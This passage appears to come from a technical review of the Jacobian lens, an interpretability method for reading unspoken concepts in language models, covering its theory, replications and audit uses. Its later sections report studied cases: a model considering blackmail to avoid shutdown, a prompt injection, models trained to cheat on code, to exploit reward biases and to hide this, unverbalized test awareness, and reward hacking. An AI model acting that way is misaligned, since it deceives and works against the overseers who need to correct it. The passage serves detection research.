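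They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered the concepts best in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and larger for arithmetic, poetry, misspellings and text in other languages. The tuned lens came last. At predicting the next token, however, the tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst.

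The advantage may not extend to very small models. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It also reports that both lenses' scores partly reflect how common a word is. Both lenses add the same constant to a given word's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Subtracting the constant did not change which lens did better.

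### Why a very small nudge might help

Regression and averaged derivatives both replace the later layers with a linear map, yet they give surprisingly different readouts. One explanation is that using a tiny nudge, which makes derivatives unreliable for predicting the effects of large changes, helps here. A regression captures whatever tends to be in the final vector when "Mars" is in the middle one, including concepts that later layers compute from it, such as "red". A derivative captures the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of "Mars", which is too little to set off any further computation, so the readout should show the concept before later layers have processed it.

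We can test this reasoning on a small example. Let m be 1 when a model is representing Mars, let c be 1 when the text asks for a colour, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose m is 1 at 1% of positions and c is 1 at 10%, independently. The later layers copy m to the "Mars" score and compute the "red" score as max(0, 2m + 2c − 3), which is 1 when both m and c are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Linear approximation | Effect of m on "Mars" | Effect of m on "red" |
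|---|---|---|
| Best linear fit over all positions | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average slope over all positions | 1 | 0.002 |
| Slope where m and c are both 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average slope for "red" is 50 times smaller than the fitted one because the unit that computes "red" is off at almost every position, and a tiny nudge cannot switch it on. But where the model is working out the colour of Mars, the unit is already on and the slope is 2. A derivative taken at that position would rank "red" above "Mars".

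A small nudge therefore doesn't start new computations, but it still passes through any that are already running. The J-lens mostly avoids this by averaging over unrelated texts, where any particular computation is usually off, so the argument depends on the averaging as much as on the small nudge.

The experiments give it moderate support. The tuned lens skips ahead to the answer, but it also differs from the J-lens in other ways, such as having a constant term. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, this constant accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens, so its predictions there depend little on the activation.

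Gurnee and colleagues' template lens is a closer comparison. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages leading up to the word, averaged the model's activations just before it, and adjusted for correlations between the activation's components. This method is a kind of regression and uses no derivatives. It found single-token intermediate concepts about as well as the J-lens did, and it still worked for words several tokens long, on which the J-lens did much worse. But in early layers it sometimes returned the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the argument predicts.

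Other results suggest that the readouts do not depend on having the exact derivative. Blocking the part of the derivative that runs through changes in attention made little difference to the quality of the readouts. The repairs for early layers show that more drastic changes to the derivative can even improve them.

### Average slopes and best-fitting lines

Stein's identity, a result from statistics, gives the exact condition under which averaged derivatives and regression agree. For a single normally distributed (Gaussian) variable h and a smooth function f that does not grow too fast:

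average of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that minimizes squared error. The identity follows from integration by parts, which turns the average slope into the average of f(h) times the negative derivative of the log-density. For a normal variable, that negative derivative is (h − mean) / Var(h). With vectors, the average slope becomes the average Jacobian, and the variance becomes a covariance matrix.

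The function f(h) = h³ illustrates the condition's effect. Its slope is 3h², so the average slope is three times the average of h². If h has a mean of zero, the slope of the best-fitting line is the average of h⁴ divided by the average of h².

| Distribution of h | Slope at the mean | Average slope | Best-fitting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 / 1 = 3 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | (1/5) / (1/3) = 0.6 |

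In both cases the gradient at the mean is zero even though h has an effect, and averaging corrects this. But for the uniform variable, the average slope is steeper than that of the best-fitting line. That line's slope is a weighted average that gives more weight to slopes near the centre, where the cubic is flatter. For a normal variable, the weights equal the density, so the average slope equals the best-fitting slope.

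Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use Stein's identity to interpret the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer vectors. They identify two sources of error:

- **Nonlinear error:** the mean squared error that remains even with the best linear map.
- **Non-Gaussian error:** the difference between the best linear map and the average Jacobian.

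For the cubic with a standard normal input, the best line leaves 40% of the output's variance unexplained, and the non-Gaussian error is zero. With the uniform input, the best line leaves 16% unexplained (a squared error of 0.023), and using a slope of 1 instead of 0.6 adds 0.053. Yan and colleagues calculate the total error by adding the squared difference in slopes, which here would be 0.16. That is correct only when the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In Qwen3-8B, they found that both errors shrink towards the end of the network, and they offer this as an explanation for the lens's poor performance in early layers.

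In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object that the identity is the wrong starting point because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few components orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this in their second error term, so the disagreement is about whether the Gaussian case is a useful approximation.

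The J-lens's results favour the objection. If activations were Gaussian, the average Jacobian would be the same matrix as a regression onto the final vectors, and the nudge argument could not explain why the J-lens shows intermediate steps that regressions skip. In the Mars example, the average Jacobian and the regression differed by a factor of 50 because m is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1, which is far from Gaussian. The J-lens also leaves out the constant that a best-fitting line normally needs, and it is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Being close to the best linear prediction therefore seems a poor explanation of why the J-lens works.

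### What survives the average

An average of matrices can be unlike any of the matrices that went into it. Suppose one text's Jacobian passes on only the first component of an activation, and another's passes on only the second. Their average passes on both at half strength, which neither Jacobian does. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. Ostrow and colleagues compared the singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the average in four open models, and they were visibly different in all four.

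Averaging can cancel an effect completely. Suppose a nudge along a direction v changes only one component of the final vector, raising it by 1 in one context and lowering it by 1 in another. If both contexts are equally common, the average effect is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Every word's J-lens vector is then perpendicular to v, so adding any amount of v to an activation leaves the whole ranked list unchanged, even though the Jacobian for either context would show the effect. Some methods of sensitivity analysis avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute or squared effects.

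Ostrow and colleagues illustrate context-dependent effects with a rule such as "today is opposite day", which changes what a model should do with everything else it reads. A concept that the model can name in most contexts probably has a fairly consistent effect on its own word, so that effect should remain after averaging. A signal that only changes how the model handles other information may have no such effect.

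#### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues express the strength of the lens's response to a direction v as a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here, a is the average size of the response, ignoring its direction. The lag coherence, ρ_τ, is the fraction of a that remains after averaging over later token positions within each context. The context coherence, ρ_c, is the fraction of that remainder left after also averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1.

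Consider a nudge whose effects on one output component are as follows:

| Context | One token later | Two tokens later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | −3 | −1 |

The average size of the four effects is 2. Averaging within each context gives +2 and −1, which have an average size of 1.5, so the lag coherence is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Averaging across the two contexts gives 0.5, so the context coherence is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The strength of the lens's response is 2 × 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, a quarter of the average effect size.

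The lens should therefore pick up information that affects many later words in the same way, such as the topic of a document, more strongly than information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens shows a concept a model has been told to keep in mind while it copies unrelated text. Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses that multiply the effect at each later position by an oscillating factor before averaging, which would pick out faster-changing information.

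They tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. When they varied how long each variable persisted, which changes the magnitude, the strongest directions of the lens matched the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When they varied lag coherence, the order was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The results for context coherence also followed the predicted order but were noisier. A variable that should have cancelled completely kept much of its context coherence in the transformer. These are toy models with known hidden variables, so they show that the mechanism is possible but not how much content it hides in a large language model.

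The formula is exact, but it describes directions, and the lens shows words. A word's J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of the directions that remain after averaging. Each direction's weight depends on how strong its effect is after averaging and how well that effect on the final vector lines up with the word's unembedding row. The lens can therefore fail to show a direction with a strong, consistent effect if that effect doesn't line up with any word.

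#### Why variance says little

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of activations. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. We therefore can't infer from the 10% figure how much of the computation the lens misses, or that J-space is unimportant.

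Suppose the later layers of a linear network multiply the first component of an activation by 10 and the second by 1. The Jacobian is the same for every input, and the lens responds most strongly to the first component. If the first component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, the first explains about 0.01% of the activation's variance. If the standard deviations are swapped, it explains about 99.99%. The swap does not change the Jacobian, which depends on what the later layers do with each component and not on how much the component varies in the data.

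### Which lens quantities mean anything

Researchers can compute many numbers from J_ℓ, such as its overall size or its largest singular value at each layer. Mazaheri shows that some of them depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Suppose a network stores the vector h at some layer. We can construct another network that stores 2h there and whose later layers halve it before using it. Both networks compute exactly the same function, but the second has half the Jacobian from that layer. More generally, multiplying the activations at layer ℓ by a positive number a_ℓ, and those at the target layer by a_target, changes the lens matrix to

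(a_target / a_ℓ) × J_ℓ

Any quantity that changes when the matrix is multiplied by a constant therefore cannot support a claim about what the network computes. The ranked list does not change, because halving the Jacobian cancels the doubling of the activation, and normalization removes any remaining scale. Ratios within one layer are also unaffected.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan and colleagues define the "energy" of a pair of positions as the squared size of the Jacobian between them, and report that the total energy falls with depth. Rescaling each layer could reverse that trend without changing the model's behaviour. They also find that a small share of position pairs contains most of a layer's energy. Rescaling doesn't affect this finding, because it multiplies the energy of every pair in the layer by the same number.

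The scale of an averaged Jacobian matters when it is used to predict an actual vector. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) averaged Jacobians over examples of a single relation, such as the one from a musician to the instrument they play. They had to multiply the result by a constant greater than 1, because the unscaled Jacobian underestimated how far the output moved. The J-lens does not need this constant, since normalization would remove it. The constant corrects only the length of the prediction, so it would not restore effects that had cancelled in the averaging.

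Even quantities that pass the rescaling test can mislead. Mazaheri measured how visible a concept was by its percentile in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, first and twenty-fifth place differ by only 0.0001, although a person reading the top ten words would see only the first. Measured by percentile, the concepts' visibility peaked at layer 26 of 64, but it peaked at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank, which distinguishes better between positions near the top. A claim about where in a network a concept becomes readable may therefore depend on how the researcher scores the list.

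### Weak early layers and attempts to repair them

The J-lens works poorly in the first part of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth. The top words are mostly noise before that range and mostly show the next token after it.

The noise has two plausible explanations. Early activations might not yet contain concepts in a form that the model could put into words, in which case there would be nothing for the lens to detect. Or the concepts might be there, but the derivatives might be too unreliable after passing through so many layers. The second possibility matters more for monitoring, because an uninformative readout would then be weak evidence about what the activation contains.

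#### Changing the backward pass

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests the second explanation by replacing the raw derivative with RelP's relevance-propagation rules, which improved attribution patching. The R-lens uses the rules for normalization, Swish and gated MLPs but leaves attention unchanged. It is otherwise constructed in the same way as the J-lens.

This often made concepts readable in much earlier layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. At the word "Jordan" in the sentence about basketball, the R-lens showed the sport at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. Some concepts appeared only in early layers. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

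The R-lens recovered more intermediate concepts in every model tested except the smallest model in each of two architectures, and its advantage grew with model size. Intervening on its directions also had larger effects in most cases. At least some of the early content that the raw derivatives did not recover was therefore present.

The improvement does not carry over to every task. *U-Space* (2026), which uses lenses to study when and why language models become uncertain, found that the R-lens gave no improvement in early layers. Its measurements with the two lenses were strongly correlated.

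#### Choosing which Jacobians to average

Yan and colleagues changed which derivatives the lens averages. Most of a layer's energy comes from two kinds of position pair. In one, the source and target are the same position or close together, which mainly helps predict the next token. In the other, one of the positions has strong connections to many others. They treated the remaining pairs as noise and rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B using only the highest-energy pairs. To score each lens, they counted the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words, and averaged the counts over the same six kinds of task that Gurnee and colleagues used.

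| Jacobians included | Average number of appearances |
|---|---|
| All position pairs | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the score by 18% but slightly lowered it for two-step factual questions. Keeping only 1% was worse than no filtering. The score increases when a lens shows the right concept in more places and includes no penalty for wrong concepts, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the list is more trustworthy overall. The results come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

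The J++ lens combines both approaches. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some source positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that produce poor readouts. They also use the R-lens's backward pass and filter out words that keep appearing without good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

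These studies used overlapping kinds of prompt but different models and scores, so their results do not give a single ranking of the repairs. WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses of this kind, provides a common set of tasks, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends it as a guide to what these lenses should be able to do.

The J++ lens combines its clusters into one matrix per layer, so opposite effects can still cancel. If a direction has an effect of +1 in one cluster and −1 in another, the combined effect is the first cluster's weight minus the second's. With equal weights, this is zero and the lens misses the direction. Discarding one cluster makes the direction visible, but with the wrong sign in that cluster's contexts. A lens with a separate matrix for each cluster could represent both effects, but it would no longer have a single direction for each word.

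## What tests of the Jacobian lens have found

The Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word by averaging the effects of infinitesimal changes to a model's activations, so a large move along that direction may not have the effect the word suggests. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making large changes to the activations of Claude models and running the remaining layers.

### Swapping one concept for another

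Most of the tests use a swap like the one that turned "Soccer" into "Rugby". It measures how much of each word's J-lens vector the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "soccer" and (0.6, 0.8) for "rugby", and the activation is (5, 0), so it contains 5 units of "soccer" and none of "rugby". After the swap, it contains 5 units of "rugby" and no "soccer", which makes it (3, 4). This moves the activation by about 4.5, almost its own length. A real activation also has thousands of other dimensions, which the swap doesn't change.

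In the largest version of the sport experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. The researchers swapped the model's choice for a random item from the same category, excluding items already among its ten most likely outputs. After the swap, the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

Researchers tested whether a J-lens vector does more than force the model to say its word. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. While the model read the question, they added the vector for a word such as "lightning". The model named the implanted word in most trials, but only at the point in its answer where it reported the thought.

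### Changing a step of reasoning

The lens is built to measure something close to whether a model will name a concept, so a better test is whether swapping that concept for another can change a conclusion that depends on it. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to "6".

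In another example, which involved planning, the model was given the line "The soldier marched into the night." The lens showed "fight" as the rhyme for the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end with "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", so the model must have been using the planned rhyme to choose that word.

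They then tried 50 two-step factual questions, replacing the unspoken step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer implied by the new step became the top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked less often in all three models.

These swaps might work only because the "spider" vector overlaps with the vector for "8", so that replacing it introduces part of the new answer. If so, swapping the step and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the step took effect about 17% earlier in the network. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic invited to review the work, found this fairly persuasive and had no good alternative explanation for the couplet. But on some prompts he tried with Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps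 were about equally effective, so this control may not give as clear a result in every model.

### Directions inside and outside J-space

Many directions in activation space might change an answer about spiders. To test whether those in J-space are special, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using derivatives. For the naming task, they averaged the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For the two-step questions, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same step in different ways and subtracted the average over all steps.

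They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 or 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions.

| What they swapped | Naming task: new item in top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
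| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row covers a test of whether the remainder has its effect because later layers use it to recompute the concept and write the result into J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

In the naming task, the researchers first rescaled every perturbation to the same length. The J-space part has 6.5% of the concept vector's variance and therefore about a quarter of its length, so rescaling made this part almost four times as large relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the two parts' effects at equal length, not at their natural sizes. Strengthening the remainder doesn't close the gap, however. In the implanted-thought experiment, the researchers tried a range of strengths for each part. At its best strength,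 the J-space part produced a report nearly as often as the J-lens vectors did, while the remainder produced few reports even at several times that strength.

### When swaps fail

If a J-lens vector represents a concept, swapping it for another should work whatever the question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

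Success depended heavily on the category. At ordinary strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the expected answer often moved up the ranking. This suggests that the swap moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, as we would expect if the activation had stayed on a plateau like those described earlier.

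A stronger swap can move the activation outside J-space, which excludes negative amounts. In the soccer example, doubling the swap's strength takes the activation to (1, 8), which contains −5 units of "soccer" and 10 of "rugby". The model may never produce such an activation on its own.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed mainly when the original concept's vector was only weakly present before the swap. The method partly explains this, because exchanging two small amounts barely changes the activation, but it doesn't explain why the vector was weak. The model might compute with small numbers outside J-space, or it might represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for their tokens. The second possibility would be a defect of the lens rather than a fact about the model, and the swaps don't distinguish it from the first.

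### Replications on other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from 25 texts instead of 1,000. They also built a lens from four texts for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, in about an hour on eight GPUs. This second lens gave reasonable results, though they did not check it closely.

*J-Space* (2026), an informal community article, tried the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test used one prompt and no intervention.

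For *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI agent measure how long a nudge keeps affecting the output in six models. At most a quarter of the nudge's immediate effect carried over to the next token. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of a nudge in the middle layers then seemed to level off, but much of this was an artifact of the short texts. In one Qwen model, 56% of the effect at 12 tokens remained at 96 tokens in the short texts, compared with 26% in texts of 4,096 tokens. The lens directions barely changed, so the result weakens claims about how long a concept stays influential more than it weakens the word lists.

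#### The failure on GPT-2

In the GPT-2 replication mentioned earlier, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer of the small model. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses were almost tied at the other.

The main test scored each lens on whether it recovered the model's own next token, and the J-lens came last on GPT-2. It also came last on that task in Sonnet 4.5, but there it was the best at showing intermediate steps, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. The first GPT-2 lens was built from only 30 texts, but one built from 150 gave almost the same result, and 10 were enough for Sonnet 4.5, so too little data is probably not the whole explanation for the low score.

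On GPT-2 small, the J-lens was also much worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because the J-lens averages over later positions, which should help it predict later words. On GPT-2 medium, the gap widened with distance. These models have only 124 million and 355 million parameters, and they may do so little multi-step reasoning in one pass that there are few intermediate concepts to find. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. A test on prompts with known intermediate steps would be more informative than either prediction score.

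### Computation that bypasses J-space

Some of the strongest evidence about what the lens misses comes from swaps that affect one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in the language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

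"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it had no effect. A word's appearance in the readout is therefore not evidence that the model is using the concept for the task.

The lens can also fail to show information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of the line length in some form. No number appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers instead asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

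A single calculation can run partly inside J-space and partly outside it. Sonnet 4.5 answers "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" with 49. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside J-space even though its result, 21, appears inside.

#### Removing J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them from the widest band cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage almost didn't change. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On grade-school mathematics, the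 removal did much less harm when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

The researchers summarize the pattern as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but say they can't predict which kind a given task will need. They also warn that training might reinforce a misaligned behaviour until it becomes automatic and no longer shows up in J-space.

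Even decisions that sound deliberate can bypass the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether Llama 3.1 8B adopts a value shown to it in an arithmetic task. The paper swapped activations between runs where the model adopted the value and runs where it did not. Swapping only the J-space part left the adoption rate at 45–47%, whether that part was limited to 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Swapping only the remainder cut the rate to zero, as did swapping the whole activation.

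This is almost the reverse of the result on two-step questions. The model is much smaller than Anthropic's, and its lens may be worse. It's also possible that the choice to trust a value doesn't depend on anything the model is disposed to put into words. Either way, the small J-space part doesn't control every decision that a person could easily describe.

### Concepts without a one-token name

The lens shows longer names only as fragments, so a reader can miss a concept that the model is using. In a scenario about blackmail, it showed "black", which a reader could easily take for a colour. The same problem affects interventions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Sonnet 4.5 answers "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer, but swapping whole-name vectors from the template lens changed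 it to "German". So the model did use a concept that could be swapped, but the J-lens had no direction for it.

What the lens can show therefore depends partly on how a developer divided text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia saw these phrases in the lens when Qwen 3.6 27B read ambiguous sentences, including English ones. Pushing activations away from these phrases made the model worse at working out the context. The finding is preliminary, but if it holds, the lens could miss a similar process in a model with an English-centred vocabulary.

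Even a complete vocabulary would leave out how concepts relate to one another. For example, a list containing "reward", "fake" and "user" doesn't show who is faking what. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognize.

### Auditing cases

Anthropic has used the lens to look for thoughts that its models don't write down. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognized the scenario as a test.

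Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-lens directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction. Across six versions of the scenario, with 30 runs each, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

Nanda points out that removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, which is a confound. The model's written reasoning becomes part of its input, so omitting "this is a test" could change its later behavior whether or not the removal erased any unwritten recognition of the test. Banning the words from the output without changing the activations would help separate the two explanations.

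Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of the 180 unaltered runs didn't mention one. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen after the removal, by our rough estimate there would be about four attempts in those runs, and there were none. However, the runs come from only six prompts, and the ones that don't mention a test may differ from the rest in other ways.

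The same confound affects a study of Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) put falsehoods into questions and examined 25 cases where the model went along with the falsehood although the correct word still appeared in the lens. Removing the false word's J-lens direction restored the correct answer in 11 cases. The correct answer never returned when they instead removed a random direction, an unrelated word's direction, the true word's direction, or the direction of a linear probe that could detect true statements with 77% accuracy. These controls show that the false word's direction matters, but a model that can no longer easily say the false word may simply output the next most likely one.

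Directions taken directly from the unembedding worked in this study too, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* seems to go too far when it calls the logit lens largely useless for interventions.

One of Anthropic's ablations is less vulnerable to this problem. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted it to ask for one. On uninterrupted tasks, where it wrote no reflections, its average dishonesty score in reports on faked software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second benchmark, the removal reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

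#### A prompt injection

A prompt injection is text planted in a document or web page to manipulate a model that reads it. In an audit of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor let the model search for recent interpretability research and returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported research progress that it had invented. On the text of the made-up results, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison".

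This case impressed Nanda more than most because the idea that the model had suspected a prompt injection was not obvious from the transcript. The lens gave investigators a possible explanation to check. The readout alone doesn't establish that this suspicion caused the omission, and Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention for this case.

#### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers sometimes train a model to have a known flaw to test whether a method can find it. Anthropic tried the lens on two such models. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks, partly from synthetic documents describing how. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens's output at the start of the model's response included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". Essentially none of these words appeared in the lens's output for a comparison model.

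The words already appeared after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may partly reflect the content of those documents rather than an intention to deceive. Nanda was not very impressed by this result, suspecting that such broad misalignment is easy to detect anyway.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to the comparison model, or when the logit lens was applied to the flawed one. Nanda considered this strong support for using the Jacobian lens to generate hypotheses, since uncovering the objective by other means had taken researchers considerable work. But narrow training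 can make a model represent its training topic constantly, so a flaw that arose naturally might be harder to detect.

Nanda judges the lens clearly useful for suggesting what a model might be thinking, but less useful for confirming it. The cases above fit that judgment. In each, a person read a list of words and proposed an interpretation, and only some of these interpretations were then tested independently.

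### The lens as a detector

To find out how often the lens is wrong, which case studies don't show, researchers have to turn the word list into a score and compare it with labels. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for test awareness by taking the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average log-probability of 100 unrelated words. Their labels came from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing unspoken test awareness. The score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

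The two readouts agree well, but neither is a ground truth. At this base rate, using one to predict the other's flags would produce many false alarms. With a typical score distribution, a threshold that catches three quarters of the flagged positions would also catch about a fifth of the others, adding almost 19,000 false flags to about 150 correct ones.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides a stricter test, in which the score had to predict, from activations just before the response, whether a purpose-built model would emit a particular marker. The table gives the AUROC for Anthropic's readout and for one based on a longer list of words.

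| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Because the same lens produced both columns, much of the difference in performance came from choosing which words to count. A developer with labelled examples can choose them well, but someone looking for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour has no such examples, and would see only noise with a poor list. Even the longer list performed close to chance on one set of prompts.

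A comment on Nanda's review describes another detector test, with criteria the commenter fixed in advance. The test used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model that silently followed hints in its prompts. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, and a baseline that weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The commenter had required a larger lead, so the test did not establish that looking inside the model was better than reading its text.

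On control prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter describes this as chance level, although the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes 0.5. The result comes from a forum comment about one small model, but few other tests of the lens have included such a simple baseline.

The absence of certain words from the lens's readout can also be evidence if a control shows that the lens would have found them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted words related to falsity while models processed false statements. In an ordinary model, which served as the control, these words appeared well above the baseline. In a model trained to accept facts from a marked part of its prompt, the counts for false statements resembled those for true ones. But the study used a lens fitted to the ordinary model for both models, and training could have moved the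 relevant directions.

### Auditing agents with different tools

Reading word lists by hand doesn't scale, so Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an automated investigator, an instance of Opus 4.6, and had it assess 18 claims about what the model was thinking in six transcripts. A tool returned the top 25 J-lens words at one layer for any token position the investigator chose. Other versions of the investigator used sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders instead. A language model graded each assessment out of ten, with up to five points for the answer and five for the evidence.

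The J-lens did about as well as natural language autoencoders on four transcripts, including one with unspoken test awareness and one in which the model silently corrected a faulty calculator. It did modestly better than sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. It fell well behind natural language autoencoders on the other two transcripts:

- **Reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0).** The model gave an even number when the user had asked for an odd one, because a reward function paid for even numbers. The lens showed "reward" and "contestant", which the investigator considered too vague to show that the model suspected a test.
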